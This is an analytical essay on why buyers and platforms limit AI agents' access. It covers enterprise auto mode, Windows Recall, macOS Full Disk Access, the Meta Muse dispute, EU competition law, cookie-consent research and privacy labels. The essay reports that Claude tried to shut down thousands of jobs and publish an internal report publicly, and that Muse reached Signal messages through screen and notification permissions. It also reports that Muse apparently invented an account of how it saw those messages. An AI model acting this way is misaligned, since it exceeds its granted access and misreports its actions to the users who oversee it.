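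The other side of the condition, the cost of tighter limits, can grow too, because programmers' time is expensive. Anthropic reports that at companies on the Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more finished code changes. Some of that gap must come from who chooses auto mode, but if tighter limits cost a company even $20 of an engineer's work each month, the buyer in the example would take the broad-access agent after all.

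Anthropic has nearly suffered the kinds of losses these buyers fear. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Another time, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped both actions, and neither case involved an attacker.

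An agent inside a company is also a tempting target for attackers, because it already has permission to use the company's systems. An attacker who takes control of it can do only as much damage as its access allows.

The people who set a company's limits on agents usually don't have to work under them every day. The security team is responsible for preventing leaks, but the limits can delay projects that engineers are responsible for finishing on time. At the payroll company Gusto, permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. For a company in that position, the realistic alternative to an agent with checks was an agent without them. Gusto adopted auto mode as a security upgrade, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

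### Security reviews and certificates

Large companies commonly review a supplier's security before buying its software. Many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines how the supplier protects its customers' data. The more demanding version tests whether the protections worked over a period of months. A supplier pays for one examination and can show the report to many customers, so they don't each have to inspect its systems.

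SOC 2 audit reports are an encouraging precedent for the hidden-quality problem. Software buyers can't see whether a supplier's employees share passwords, but they can refuse to buy without a report, which gives suppliers a reason to pay for security that customers can't see. A seller of low-access agents could use a similar report to prove that its credentials expire within an hour, and an insurer could ask for the same proof.

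But SOC 2 does not require a product to limit its access. The auditor checks the supplier's controls against general criteria, and a well-run company can meet them while selling an agent that reads every mailbox. To issue a useful certificate for agents, auditors would need to test which files and accounts an agent can reach, and which actions it can take, when someone tries to misuse it. Otherwise the certificate would reassure buyers equally about agents with broad access and agents with little.

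Isolating an agent can even count against it in a security review. Companies often run software that watches their computers for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams assessed Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained the agent. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve records afterwards, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. These buyers cared about risk, but they wanted to see what the agent was doing as well as limit it.

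### Unused permissions and unapproved agents

Companies already give employees far more access than they use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) examined 2.4 million users of business software and found that 96% of their permissions went unused over 90 days. Oso sells software for controlling permissions, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure. The figure also describes people's permissions in general, not what agents needed or did.

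Taken at face value, the finding suggests that an agent could do nearly all of its work without most of its user's permissions. But some important permissions are rarely used, such as those for closing the yearly accounts or restoring a system after a failure. Many of these would go unused in a 90-day window and be counted as waste. The figure also misses some excess access, because Oso counts permission to read customer records as fully used if an employee opens a single record.

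Companies have tolerated overly broad access partly because employees rarely explore what their accounts allow. An agent may try every tool it can find when its first attempt fails. Yet Oso cites research by the security company CyberArk in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged access controls to agents as to people.

Some agents used at work were never reviewed, such as the personal agents that Heaton describes staff connecting to their work email. Unreviewed features can also arrive inside a product the company has approved. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* reports finding a trial feature called Dispatch on a company's Team plan in September 2026, although Anthropic's documentation said it was only for individual subscribers. The guide also reports that administrators had no documented way to turn Dispatch off, and that Claude's ability to operate other applications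 on screen has no sandbox and no company-wide controls. Harmonic sells security products, so it looks for such gaps, but an administrator could check these claims.

Strict limits can make employees more likely to use unapproved agents. If the company's agent refuses half of an employee's requests, the employee may use a personal one that refuses nothing, and the company then has neither the limits nor a record of what the agent did. A low-access agent at work therefore has to be good enough that employees don't switch to another one.

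### Paying for control

Companies value control over how much access an agent gets. Anthropic lets administrators set the default mode for everyone, turn auto mode off, and list the folders that Cowork may open. Users can limit Cowork to reading a folder, or let it change files but not delete them. When auto mode became the default for other customers, Enterprise customers kept the old setting so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic expected to move them within about a month, but in late October it was still promising to email them before the switch.

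Some companies that bought this control then let their agents do more, which is less encouraging for companies selling agents that take less access. The health company Garner Health used it to give auto mode to all 550 employees, and no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of approved commands. Adobe and the robotics company Nuro also run auto mode by default, in Nuro's case for research agents that work overnight. Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, so a company that rejected the product would not appear among them.

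The evidence therefore fits a demand for control better than a demand for less access. Companies will accept limits that block little useful work, such as read-only access to a database, and these limits can help a seller get its agent into places that would otherwise refuse it. Limits that stop useful work are harder to sell. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about granting permissions one task at a time and withdrawing them afterwards. It considers the approach promising but notes that much of an agent's value lies in recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

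Vendors that specialize in low-access agents are in a difficult position because corporate buyers can get many of the same limits by changing the settings of a broad-access agent, and can loosen them later without switching vendors. The specialists have their best chance where those settings don't exist or take too much work to maintain. A small company with no security team, for example, may prefer an agent that comes with narrow access to one it has to configure.

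## Windows Recall, Mac disk access and limits set by the operating system

A company's administrators can limit an agent only for their own staff, but Microsoft and Apple can limit it for everyone who uses Windows or macOS, because the operating system controls which files a program may open and whether it may record the screen. Both companies have tightened such limits since 2024, after public criticism. Both also make assistants, so they have a reason to be stricter with other companies' agents than with their own.

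### A picture of the screen every few seconds

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for its new Copilot+ PCs, which have chips designed to run AI models without the cloud. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds and read the text in it, so users could later search for anything they had seen. The pictures would stay on the PC. Recall couldn't send or buy anything, so it was not an agent, but it would have collected more about its user than most agents read. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default when the PCs went on sale on 18 June.

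Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had once worked at Microsoft, examined an early version of Recall and found that it kept the text from the screenshots in an ordinary database file. Windows encrypted the disk, which protects a stolen laptop, but once the user logged in, a malicious program running under their account could read and copy the file. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, then published TotalRecall, a free tool that extracted and searched the archive. Malicious programs could already steal files and saved passwords, but with Recall they could also take messages the user had since deleted and web pages the user had opened once.

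On 7 June, Microsoft made Recall opt-in during PC setup. Users would also have to verify their identity with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN before searching. A week later, the company withdrew Recall from the launch to test it with volunteers first. The volunteers received it in November 2024, and the general release began in April 2025, ten months late.

The criticism led Microsoft to change Recall's default and the way it stores data. The released version encrypts the screenshots, keeps the keys in an isolated part of the computer's memory, and lets users remove the feature. But it still keeps a searchable record of the screen, and once a user turns it on, it records every app the user has not excluded, apart from private browsing windows. Microsoft gave up fairly little by changing the default, because it could still offer Recall to everyone who wanted it. Microsoft does not appear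 to have published how many people turn Recall on, so it is hard to know how much recording the new default prevented.

An opt-in setting also doesn't protect the other people in a conversation. If one person turns Recall on, it can save messages that a friend sent in confidence and set to disappear. In May 2025, Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. Microsoft offered no setting for this, so Signal used one meant for copy-protected films, which makes the window appear blank in any screenshot. Signal warned that this could interfere with screen readers, which blind people rely on, and let users turn the block off. The Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard announced their own blocks that July.

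Signal and Brave could each protect only their own app. AdGuard's setting disabled Recall for the whole PC, but only for people who used AdGuard. Microsoft could have given every app a simple way to opt out of Recall.

### Six folders in Windows

A similar dispute about agents began in late 2025. Microsoft was testing a feature that gives an agent its own account and desktop on a Windows 11 PC so that it can work in the background. Microsoft's support page said the agent could read and change files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos folders. Microsoft also warned there that prompt injection could make the agent send out data or install malicious software.

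The feature was off until an administrator turned it on. After that, agents could by default reach the six folders, where many people keep nearly all their personal files. Critics asked why Microsoft would describe a danger and open the folders anyway.

In December 2025, Microsoft began requiring agents to request access to the user's files. The user could always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it. The permission apparently covered all six folders together, so someone who wanted help with holiday photos would also have to give the agent access to their tax returns. As with Recall, Microsoft changed the default in response to criticism but went ahead with the agents.

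### One permission for the whole Mac

macOS protects certain data, including email, messages and browsing history, even from programs the user has installed. A backup program has to copy all of it, so eight years ago Apple created a permission called Full Disk Access, which lifts most of those protections at once.

A single permission can expose so much because apps store their data in files. Apple's Messages app, for example, keeps conversations in a database on the Mac's disk. A program with permission to read the whole disk can read that database without opening Messages or asking the people who wrote the messages.

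Many apps that need only part of this data have had to ask for all of it. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, gives the example of SpamSieve, a spam filter he develops, which needs the user's email but not their messages or browsing history. macOS offered no way to ask for email alone. Apps also could not request the permission in a standard dialog, so each gave its own instructions for finding the right page in the Mac's settings. Tsai argues that this made it normal for ordinary apps to ask for everything, which makes it easier for a dishonest app to do the same. Users also cannot see afterwards what an app has read.

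An agent built to help with messages therefore had a good reason to request far more access than it needed. The maker of a low-access agent would have had the same problem, because macOS offered no narrower permission.

### The dispute over Muse

Meta says the columnist Jason Aten must have turned on two settings, Full Disk Access and a connector for the Messages app, before Muse could read his private messages. Aten says he turned on neither, and Muse told him that it had seen the messages in his notifications. IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, cites Meta's David Singleton as saying that the connector's options stay grey until Full Disk Access is on, that the user has to confirm that choice in the Mac's own settings, and that Muse then restarts.

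Manton Reece, a Mac developer, tested the claim by adding code to his own app that tried to open the Messages database, but macOS blocked it (Reece, 2026, *Muse privacy and trust*). He then tried to reach the database by controlling another program that had the permission, but this produced a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece believes Muse made up its explanation about notifications. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, thinks Aten granted the permission and won't admit it, while Tsai suggests Aten may have forgotten granting it or not understood what he was allowing.

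These tests support Meta's account of the Messages database, but an agent can also read messages from the screen. In November, Reuters tested with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, how Muse could reach Signal chats. On an Android phone, Muse used its permission to read notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings. In both cases it bypassed Meta's connector tool and relied on permissions the user had granted during setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026).

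Screen access might explain how Muse could read Aten's messages with Full Disk Access turned off, though nobody has shown that Muse used it. Aten writes about technology professionally, yet he and the company that made the app could not agree on what he had allowed. Most users would have even more trouble working out what an agent can reach. That is a reason to expect θ, the share of their own risk that buyers notice, to stay low unless the operating system makes access more visible.

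The iPhone result is encouraging for anyone who wants the operating system to set limits. Apple has always kept iPhone apps largely separate, and an agent can't get a user to undo that with a few taps. Muse still attracted plenty of iPhone users. But much of its work for them happens in Meta's cloud, where it connects directly to services such as the user's email provider. Even if the operating system stops an agent from reading the phone's mail app, the user can still give it access to the same mailbox online.

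### Apple's new controls

On 2 October 2026, shortly after Aten's report, Apple told developers that it would tighten Full Disk Access. It said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding", and that the risk would grow as agents became more capable. Apple also said that an app with this access can compromise the privacy of the people its user communicates with (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). It gave no date or details for the change at that stage.

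The details came on 16 November with a test version of macOS 27.3. Dent (2026), in *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, described them the next day as a way to limit agents' access to the Mac's disk. For most apps, the default button for granting access is now "Choose Folders". Users can still give an app access to the whole disk, but it takes much longer. According to Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", press a separate red button for each type of data, turn on the permission, enter a password and confirm the change. A red stop sign then stays beside the app's name in the settings.

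Apple also split the permission that lets one app control others. Previously, a single switch let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and operate any other app. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a report that users will be able to let an automation tool control Mail, for example, but not Messages. They can also make an app ask every time it needs access. An indicator at the top of the screen shows when one app is controlling another. For agents, these changes matter at least as much as the new disk controls, because Reuters' testers reached Signal through the screen, not the disk.

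| | Before macOS 27.3 | In the test version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading protected files | Everything or nothing | Chosen folders by default, everything after several warnings |
| Controlling other apps | Every app | Chosen apps, or every app after several warnings |
| How long access lasts | Until the user withdraws it | The same, or one request at a time |
| Apps that already had access | | Keep it |

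The last row shows a large gap, because the new rules apply only to new requests, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*. Someone who gave Muse access to the whole disk in September will therefore keep sharing it unless they change the setting, and the people who adopted agents earliest probably granted the most access.

### What app makers have to do

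Apple told developers to make sure their apps still work when they can reach only some folders or apps. Developers also have to change how they guide new users, because they still can't specify in macOS which folders an app needs or check which ones the user chose. They have to explain what to choose in the app's own instructions, which users may not follow. Apple advises users who are unsure what to choose to contact the developer. Makers of backup and accessibility apps can apply for an exemption that keeps the old process for new installations, and known apps of these kinds keep it for now.

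In October, the writer John Gruber worried that Apple would make him authorise his usual apps every time they did something, but after seeing the new version, he thought it gave users more control. Tsai is less satisfied and wants a read-only option, so that an app could see files without being able to damage them. That would be especially useful for agents, since many tasks require them to read a folder but not change it. The developer Kevin Grant pointed out that each app now has to handle many combinations of permissions, and doubted that users would understand what they were choosing.

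People who run agents had a different complaint. In remarks collected in *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026), OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joked that people had asked Apple for fewer alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision, and that Apple had responded with frightening new ones. He added that he could not leave an agent to build apps unattended even on a Mac that held no personal data. His complaint is fair, because the new screens look the same whether a Mac holds someone's medical records or nothing at all. Users therefore face the same effort even where ΔL, the reduction in expected harm, is close to zero.

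In the buyer's condition, Apple's design mainly lowers f, the extra effort of choosing low access. An agent that asks for the whole disk used to be no harder to set up than one that needed a single folder. Now it takes more clicks, which can push f below zero. The warnings should also raise θ, at least the first time someone reads them. But the evidence from coding agents suggests that people stop reading warnings they see often, and Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, expects experienced users to click through these happily.

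Viticci also suggests that the controls might help rival agents. People who distrust Meta or OpenAI could let an agent see one folder instead of refusing to install it. More people would then use agents, but each agent would have less access. This outcome depends on agents working well with partial access. A company that wants the whole disk could make its product stop working, or ask repeatedly, until the user gives in. Apple told app makers to handle limited access gracefully, which is weaker than its rule that apps may not withhold features from people who refuse tracking.

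### Siri and its rivals

Viticci writes that Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has capabilities comparable to Full Disk Access without the same permission process, and that it doesn't appear in the list of apps with that access. Before the details came out, the blogger Nick Heer predicted that Apple would exempt Siri. He doesn't think Apple's motive was to protect Siri, but he believes a lack of competition is part of the reason Siri was poor for a decade.

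Tsai argues that people install Muse because it can do more than Siri, and that they want it to read some of their mail or messages. In October, Apple let them share everything or nothing, and then discouraged them from sharing everything. The new folder and app choices address much of this complaint, but users of Siri's rivals still see several warnings that Siri users do not. The tracking prompt led to similar accusations, and the German competition authority insisted that Apple's rules must not favour its own services.

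Exempting the owner's agent could also defeat the purpose of the limits. Suppose the buyer in the invented example can choose between a rival's agent and one made by the owner of the operating system. Access to the whole disk adds $6 of useful tasks and $6 of risk that the buyer notices, so these cancel out. Choosing folders takes $2 worth of effort a month, and getting through the warnings for the whole disk takes $3. The buyer's net gain is then:

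| Agent | Owner's agent exempt | Same rule for both |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's, chosen folders | −$2 | −$2 |
| Rival's, whole disk | −$3 | −$3 |
| Owner's, whole disk | $0 | −$3 |

If the operating system owner's broad-access agent is exempt from the limits, the buyer chooses it. The limits then move a customer from one company to another without reducing access. If the limits apply to both companies, the buyer does best with an agent that reads only chosen folders.

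The example assumes the two agents are equally risky, which Apple would dispute. Siri does some of its work on the device, and Apple says its servers keep no readable record of the rest. These measures improve privacy but don't limit what Siri can do, so an exemption based on them would make sense for reading data but much less for taking actions.

### What European law requires

Article 6(7) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platform companies to give other firms free access to the same operating system features that their own products use. The platform companies may take strictly necessary and proportionate security measures, but they must justify them. The act also requires them to let users easily change default settings that steer people towards the companies' own services.

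The European Commission has applied these duties to iOS, iPadOS, Android and Windows. Its original decisions left out macOS, which has far fewer users, so the dispute over Full Disk Access falls largely outside the act. The iPhone matters more because Apple gives Siri access to personal information on the phone that rival assistants can't get.

Apple argues that the act could force it to hand over private data. In December 2024, it complained that Meta had made 15 requests for access to iPhone features, more than any other company. Apple said granting them all could let Meta read users' messages and emails, see their calls and scan their photos. Meta replied that Apple uses privacy as an excuse whenever someone challenges its control. In 2025, the Commission ordered Apple to open several features to other companies' devices, such as showing iPhone notifications on rival smartwatches. Apple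 objected that notifications contain sensitive text that even Apple cannot see, and it challenged the order in court.

Both companies can now cite Muse as evidence for their positions. It read Signal messages through notifications on Android, which is close to what Apple had warned about. But many people had chosen to install it because it did things their phone's own assistant did not.

Google faces the same question about Gemini, its AI assistant. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The Commission wants rivals to have an equal chance to compete in a fast-moving market. Google says Android is already open and that further rules could harm users' privacy and security. Both sides have a point. An assistant that can't work with other apps will lose to one that can, even if it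 is better in other ways, but each additional company that receives such access could misuse it or lose control of it.

A low-access agent benefits less from these rights than a broad-access agent does, because it is designed to reach less, but it might still depend on them. For instance, if only Gemini can add an event to the calendar without opening the whole calendar, a small rival would have to ask for access to the whole calendar or leave the feature out.

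### The same limits for the owner's agent

Competition law conflicts less with limiting an assistant's access than this dispute suggests. Article 6(7) requires equal access but sets no minimum. If Apple let Siri read only the apps a user had chosen, it could in principle hold every rival to the same limit. A platform owner can therefore comply either by opening its system to others or by restricting its own assistant.

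A neutral rule would put the operating system owner's agent in the same list of permissions as its rivals, with the same warnings, default limit to chosen folders, and indicator when it controls another app. Exemptions would depend on what a program does, as Apple's do for backup programs and screen readers, not on who made it. Microsoft came close to this in Windows, where its own Copilot was the first agent to use the separate accounts and had to work within them.

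Identical wording might not be enough, though. App makers can offer Siri ready-made actions, such as adding an item to a list, so Siri doesn't need to read the screen. Banning all agents from reading the screen would barely affect Siri but could severely limit a rival that lacked those actions. The rule would have to cover what an agent can find out or do, regardless of the method, so that if Siri can learn the date of a dinner from a message, a rival with the user's permission can too.

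Under a neutral rule, Apple, as the operating system's owner, would also lose the ability to present Siri as the assistant that simply works while its competitors display red warnings, and some of its customers would find Siri more annoying. No company is likely to accept that voluntarily, so the rule would probably need a regulator to enforce it.

Regulators could check compliance without seeing anyone's source code. Reuters' testers asked one agent to read the same kind of message on three operating systems. A regulator could instead ask several agents, including the operating system owner's, to read the same message on one device with each permission on and then off. If only the owner's agent could still answer with the permission off, the limit would not be neutral.

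## Consent banners, security labels and secure-by-default law

A regulator that wanted agents to take less access could learn from years of rules on personal data and connected devices. Some of these rules make companies ask for consent, while others put a label on the product or dictate its default settings. Researchers have studied consent rules in detail, with mostly discouraging results. There is less evidence on labels, and the main European law on secure settings does not fully apply until December 2027.

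### Consent on paper

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertising companies use them to recognise the same browser on other sites. Under the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, a site needs consent before it stores or reads anything that isn't strictly necessary for the service the visitor asked for. A site can remember what is in a shopping basket without consent, but it needs consent to track the visitor for advertising. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard for consent, which now has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the visitor has to do something to give it.

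*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains that under the GDPR, scrolling down a page does not count as consent, a site may not tick boxes in advance, and refusing must be as easy as accepting. On paper, these rules call for a banner very like Apple's tracking prompt. But Apple controlled most of the wording and enforcement, whereas each website designs its own banner and usually earns more if visitors accept.

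In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues used a program to scan the 10,000 most popular British websites and collected 680 consent banners made with five leading tools. They checked whether visitors had to act to consent, whether refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting, and whether all optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three tests, and half had no button for refusing everything. The typical site that named its tracking partners listed 315 of them. Where sites described their partners, the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words, or half an hour's reading.

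*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a worse count, in which 297 of 300 news sites used dark patterns (designs that steer people towards one answer). Enforcement can improve banners. In January 2022, the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them.

A well-designed banner still doesn't guarantee that a refusal works. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (2022) found that in many cases companies kept collecting and sharing data about users who had opted out. Another study, cited by Nouwens and colleagues, found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything.

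### How a banner's design changes the answer

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In one experiment, visitors saw a list of cookie categories, such as analytics and marketing, with the boxes either all ticked or all unticked in advance. The researchers compared the results with records from about 2,000 websites that used banners from the company Cookiebot.

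| Whose visitors | Boxes at the start | Accepted everything | Refused everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | Unticked | 0.16% | 99.84% |
| German shopping site | Ticked | 83.55% | 16.45% |
| Cookiebot's customers | Unticked | 5.59% | 94.41% |
| Cookiebot's customers | Ticked | 98.84% | 1.16% |

The shares leave out people who ignored the banner or chose only some categories. Even so, probably none of these numbers measures what visitors wanted, since most visitors seem to have submitted whatever choices the site had preselected.

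Hiding the refuse button also raises consent. Nouwens and colleagues had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added banners to the sites they visited. Removing the refuse button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) used a similar extension with 563 Americans and found a smaller effect. During a week of ordinary browsing, hiding the refuse button cut refusals from 14% to about 5% but raised full acceptance only from 61% to about 66%. Changing the colour or order of the buttons made little difference.

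The 61% acceptance rate comes from a banner that showed every option plainly. Only 36% of people who saw Apple's prompt agreed to tracking. To explain the gap, Farronato and colleagues point to Apple's discouraging wording and suspect that some phone data are more sensitive. People who agree to install a research extension are probably also less worried about tracking than most. Still, the study found no sign that a large majority would refuse tracking if shown an honest banner.

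Closing the banner without answering was the second most common response in ordinary browsing. More than half of participants (52.2%) believed that this meant refusing, but most American sites treat it as acceptance.

### What it costs to keep asking

The participants in that study spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a plain banner and visited about 53 different sites a week. If every site showed a banner and an hour of a person's time were worth $36, the weekly cost would be

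53 × 7.34 ÷ 3,600 × $36 ≈ $3.89

or almost $17 a month. Valuing every spare second at the average wage is generous. But this cost is f in the buyer's condition, and in the invented example f was only $2, while the buyer noticed $6 worth of added safety. If the law made agents ask for permission as often as websites do, the questions could cost users more than the protection was worth to them. Consent could also raise θ, the share of their own risk that people notice, but only if they read what they are agreeing to. In Nouwens's experiment, 93% of responses never went beyond the banner's first page.

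Farronato and colleagues used their data to estimate how much users would gain from different rules. The best rule for individual sites had banners show every option plainly and treated closing the banner as acceptance. It was worth 60 cents a week more to each user than usual American practice. It slightly beat the European approach, which treats closing the banner as refusal, because most participants wanted to accept. Telling users what closing the banner does would add another 20 cents. Letting them choose once for all sites, in the browser, would add $3.70 more, mostly by saving time.

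In the May 2026 version of the paper, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) estimate that browser-level controls bring two and a half times the benefit of banning manipulative designs. The 2025 figures implied a multiple of about seven, so the finding that browser-level controls help more seems more reliable than the estimate of how much more.

Acceptance may be a worse default for agents than for cookies. The researchers counted only users' own gains and losses, but an agent that reads an inbox also exposes the people who wrote the messages.

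### One choice for every site

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting people make their consent choices once, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a one-click choice that would last six months, or preferences saved in the browser or operating system. In June 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, published a paper that removed the browser option after intense lobbying in which Google played a central role, according to PPC Land.

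The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Sites would no longer need consent for cookies that provide a service, measure audiences or keep a device secure, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. That would remove some banners, but not those for advertising. Parliament had not settled its own position by then and could still restore the browser signal. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the groups in Parliament were still far apart in October, so that deadline looks optimistic.

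Polish diplomats warned that the browser signal could "lead to a competitive advantage for the largest technology entities", according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. Google, for example, makes the most popular browser and also sells advertising. Like the browser signal, a single access setting for every agent would save users a lot of effort, but the companies best placed to provide it, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, have their own assistants.

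### What happened to the data

The GDPR did reduce tracking somewhat, despite the bad banners. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied a company that places advertisements on travel sites around the world. They compared European sites with sites in countries the law did not affect. The number of cookies the company saw fell by 12.5%, but the remaining visitors were 8% more trackable, meaning that a larger share of them turned up repeatedly in the data. Together, these figures imply

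0.875 × 1.08 ≈ 0.945

so the number of people the company could follow over time fell by only about 5.5%.

Aridor and colleagues think many of the people who refused had already been deleting or blocking cookies. Before the law, these people looked like new visitors each time they returned. Afterwards they disappeared from the data, which made everyone else easier to follow. Advertisers bid more for the visitors who remained, and the fall in the company's revenue was not statistically significant. Some sites were breaking the law at the time, so full compliance might have had a larger effect.

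Smaller firms seem to have fared worse. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that they reduced their connections to outside technology providers. Most providers lost market share, while Google gained it. Familiar sites also had an advantage in the American experiment, where people were 3 percentage points more likely to accept cookies from a site they had heard of, and another 7 points more likely if they normally visited it. An unknown maker of low-access agents would have to ask for consent too, and people would probably trust it less than a company they already used.

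The main danger of a consent rule for agents is that a seller could comply with it by making one broad request. Matt Robb tapped "always allow" before Muse gave out his address. A lawyer could call that tap a clear affirmative act, but it is much more doubtful that his consent was specific and informed.

### What labels have achieved

A label is meant to raise θ without interrupting anyone. Some evidence suggests that buyers would pay for what it describes. In 2023, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues published an experiment in which 180 participants had a financial incentive to answer honestly. Participants would pay significantly more for smart devices whose labels described better security and privacy. They put the highest value on cloud storage that did not identify them and the lowest on two-step login, mainly because it was inconvenient. A label for a low-access agent would advertise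 some of the same inconvenience.

The information also has to be true. Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, but developers fill them in themselves. Kollnig and colleagues checked these labels while studying the effects of Apple's tracking prompt. About 22% of the apps claimed to collect no data, yet four in five of those contained at least one tracking library. A library can sit unused, but roughly two-thirds of the apps that claimed to collect no data contacted a known tracking company as soon as they were first opened.

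An earlier attempt at labels that software could read also failed. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let a website describe its privacy policy in a standard code, which a browser could compare with the user's wishes. The meters that helped shoppers find battery sellers with better privacy relied on P3P. Nouwens and colleagues explain that ordinary site owners found P3P too complex, and that no regulator pressed browser makers to use it.

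Singapore has done better with labels for connected devices. Its Cyber Security Agency launched a four-level scheme in 2020. Manufacturers declare that their products meet the requirements for the lower two levels, and an independent laboratory tests products for the upper two. Singapore made the lowest level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers, and Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise its labels. Hundreds of products now have a label. This shows that manufacturers will take part when a label helps them sell, but it doesn't show how much buyers rely on the label.

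The voluntary US Cyber Trust Mark has struggled. The White House launched it in January 2025 for wireless consumer devices such as cameras and baby monitors. The testing company chosen to run it, UL Solutions, withdrew that December after the Federal Communications Commission began investigating UL Solutions' links with China. The mark would not have covered an agent sold as software.

### A label for an agent's access

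A useful label for an agent would have to describe more than data collection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Buyers would also need to know how long the agent's access lasts and how easily that access can grow. The label for an email agent might look like this.

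| What the label states | Example | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | One mailbox, no attached files | The email service |
| Actions it can take | Write drafts, but not send or delete | The email service or a test laboratory |
| How long access lasts | One hour after each task | The email service |
| What it infers and remembers | No profile of the user, memory erased after 30 days | An auditor inside the seller's systems |
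| How access can grow | One request per task, no "always allow" | Anyone who tests the product |

The email service could check much of this with little effort, because it issues the agent's credential and has a record of what that credential permits. Sellers could not easily lie about the part it checks. The service could also show the label on the screen where the user connects the agent. But the largest email services belong to Google and Microsoft, which would then be labelling their rivals' agents as well as their own, so an outside laboratory would still be useful.

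It is also better for a label to describe the limits set by a credential than a model's good behaviour. A laboratory might find that a model almost never takes more access than it needs, but the seller could replace that model the next week. The new model would still be unable to send email through a credential that doesn't allow it.

A label that lists only an agent's initial access can also mislead buyers, because users often loosen the limits later, as they do with coding agents. A good label would also report how much access typical users have granted after a month.

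Testing costs small sellers more per customer. If a laboratory charged a hypothetical $30,000, a company with 5,000 customers would pay $6 per customer, while one with 5 million would pay less than a cent. If the email service generated the label from the credential instead, both companies would pay almost nothing, but the fourth row of the table would remain unverified.

### Data protection by default

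Article 25 of the GDPR protects people even if they don't read banners or labels. It requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data they collect, how far they process it, how long they keep it and who can access it. Regulators enforce it. In 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts had been public by default.

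The rule could make a large difference if it worked as written. Utz and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed every purpose when the boxes started unticked, and they suggest that many data-driven web services might not survive proper enforcement. For agents, the rule mainly changes who has to make an effort. An indifferent buyer, like the one in the earlier example of defaults, would get less access, but a buyer who wanted the extra tasks badly enough would still change the setting.

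Article 25 already applies to agents that process personal data, but what it requires depends on the purpose. An agent for finding last month's electricity bill needs very little data, while a company that promises an agent that understands everything its user cares about could argue that it needs almost all of the user's data. In January 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned that companies might define an agent's purposes too broadly so that it could take on open-ended tasks. Unless regulators insist on a separate purpose for each task, sellers of broad-access agents may be able to avoid the default by stating a broad purpose.

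The article also applies only to whoever decides why and how to process the data. That would usually include a company running an agent in its own cloud, but not normally someone using OpenClaw at home for personal matters or a software maker that never handles its users' data. The law counts deleting or disclosing personal data as processing, so it covers some of what agents do, but an agent that wastes its user's money may not break any data protection rule.

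The duty is relatively mild for small firms because the law takes the cost of protective measures into account. A company whose agent reads little has less to justify and protect, which gives sellers of low-access agents a modest advantage.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

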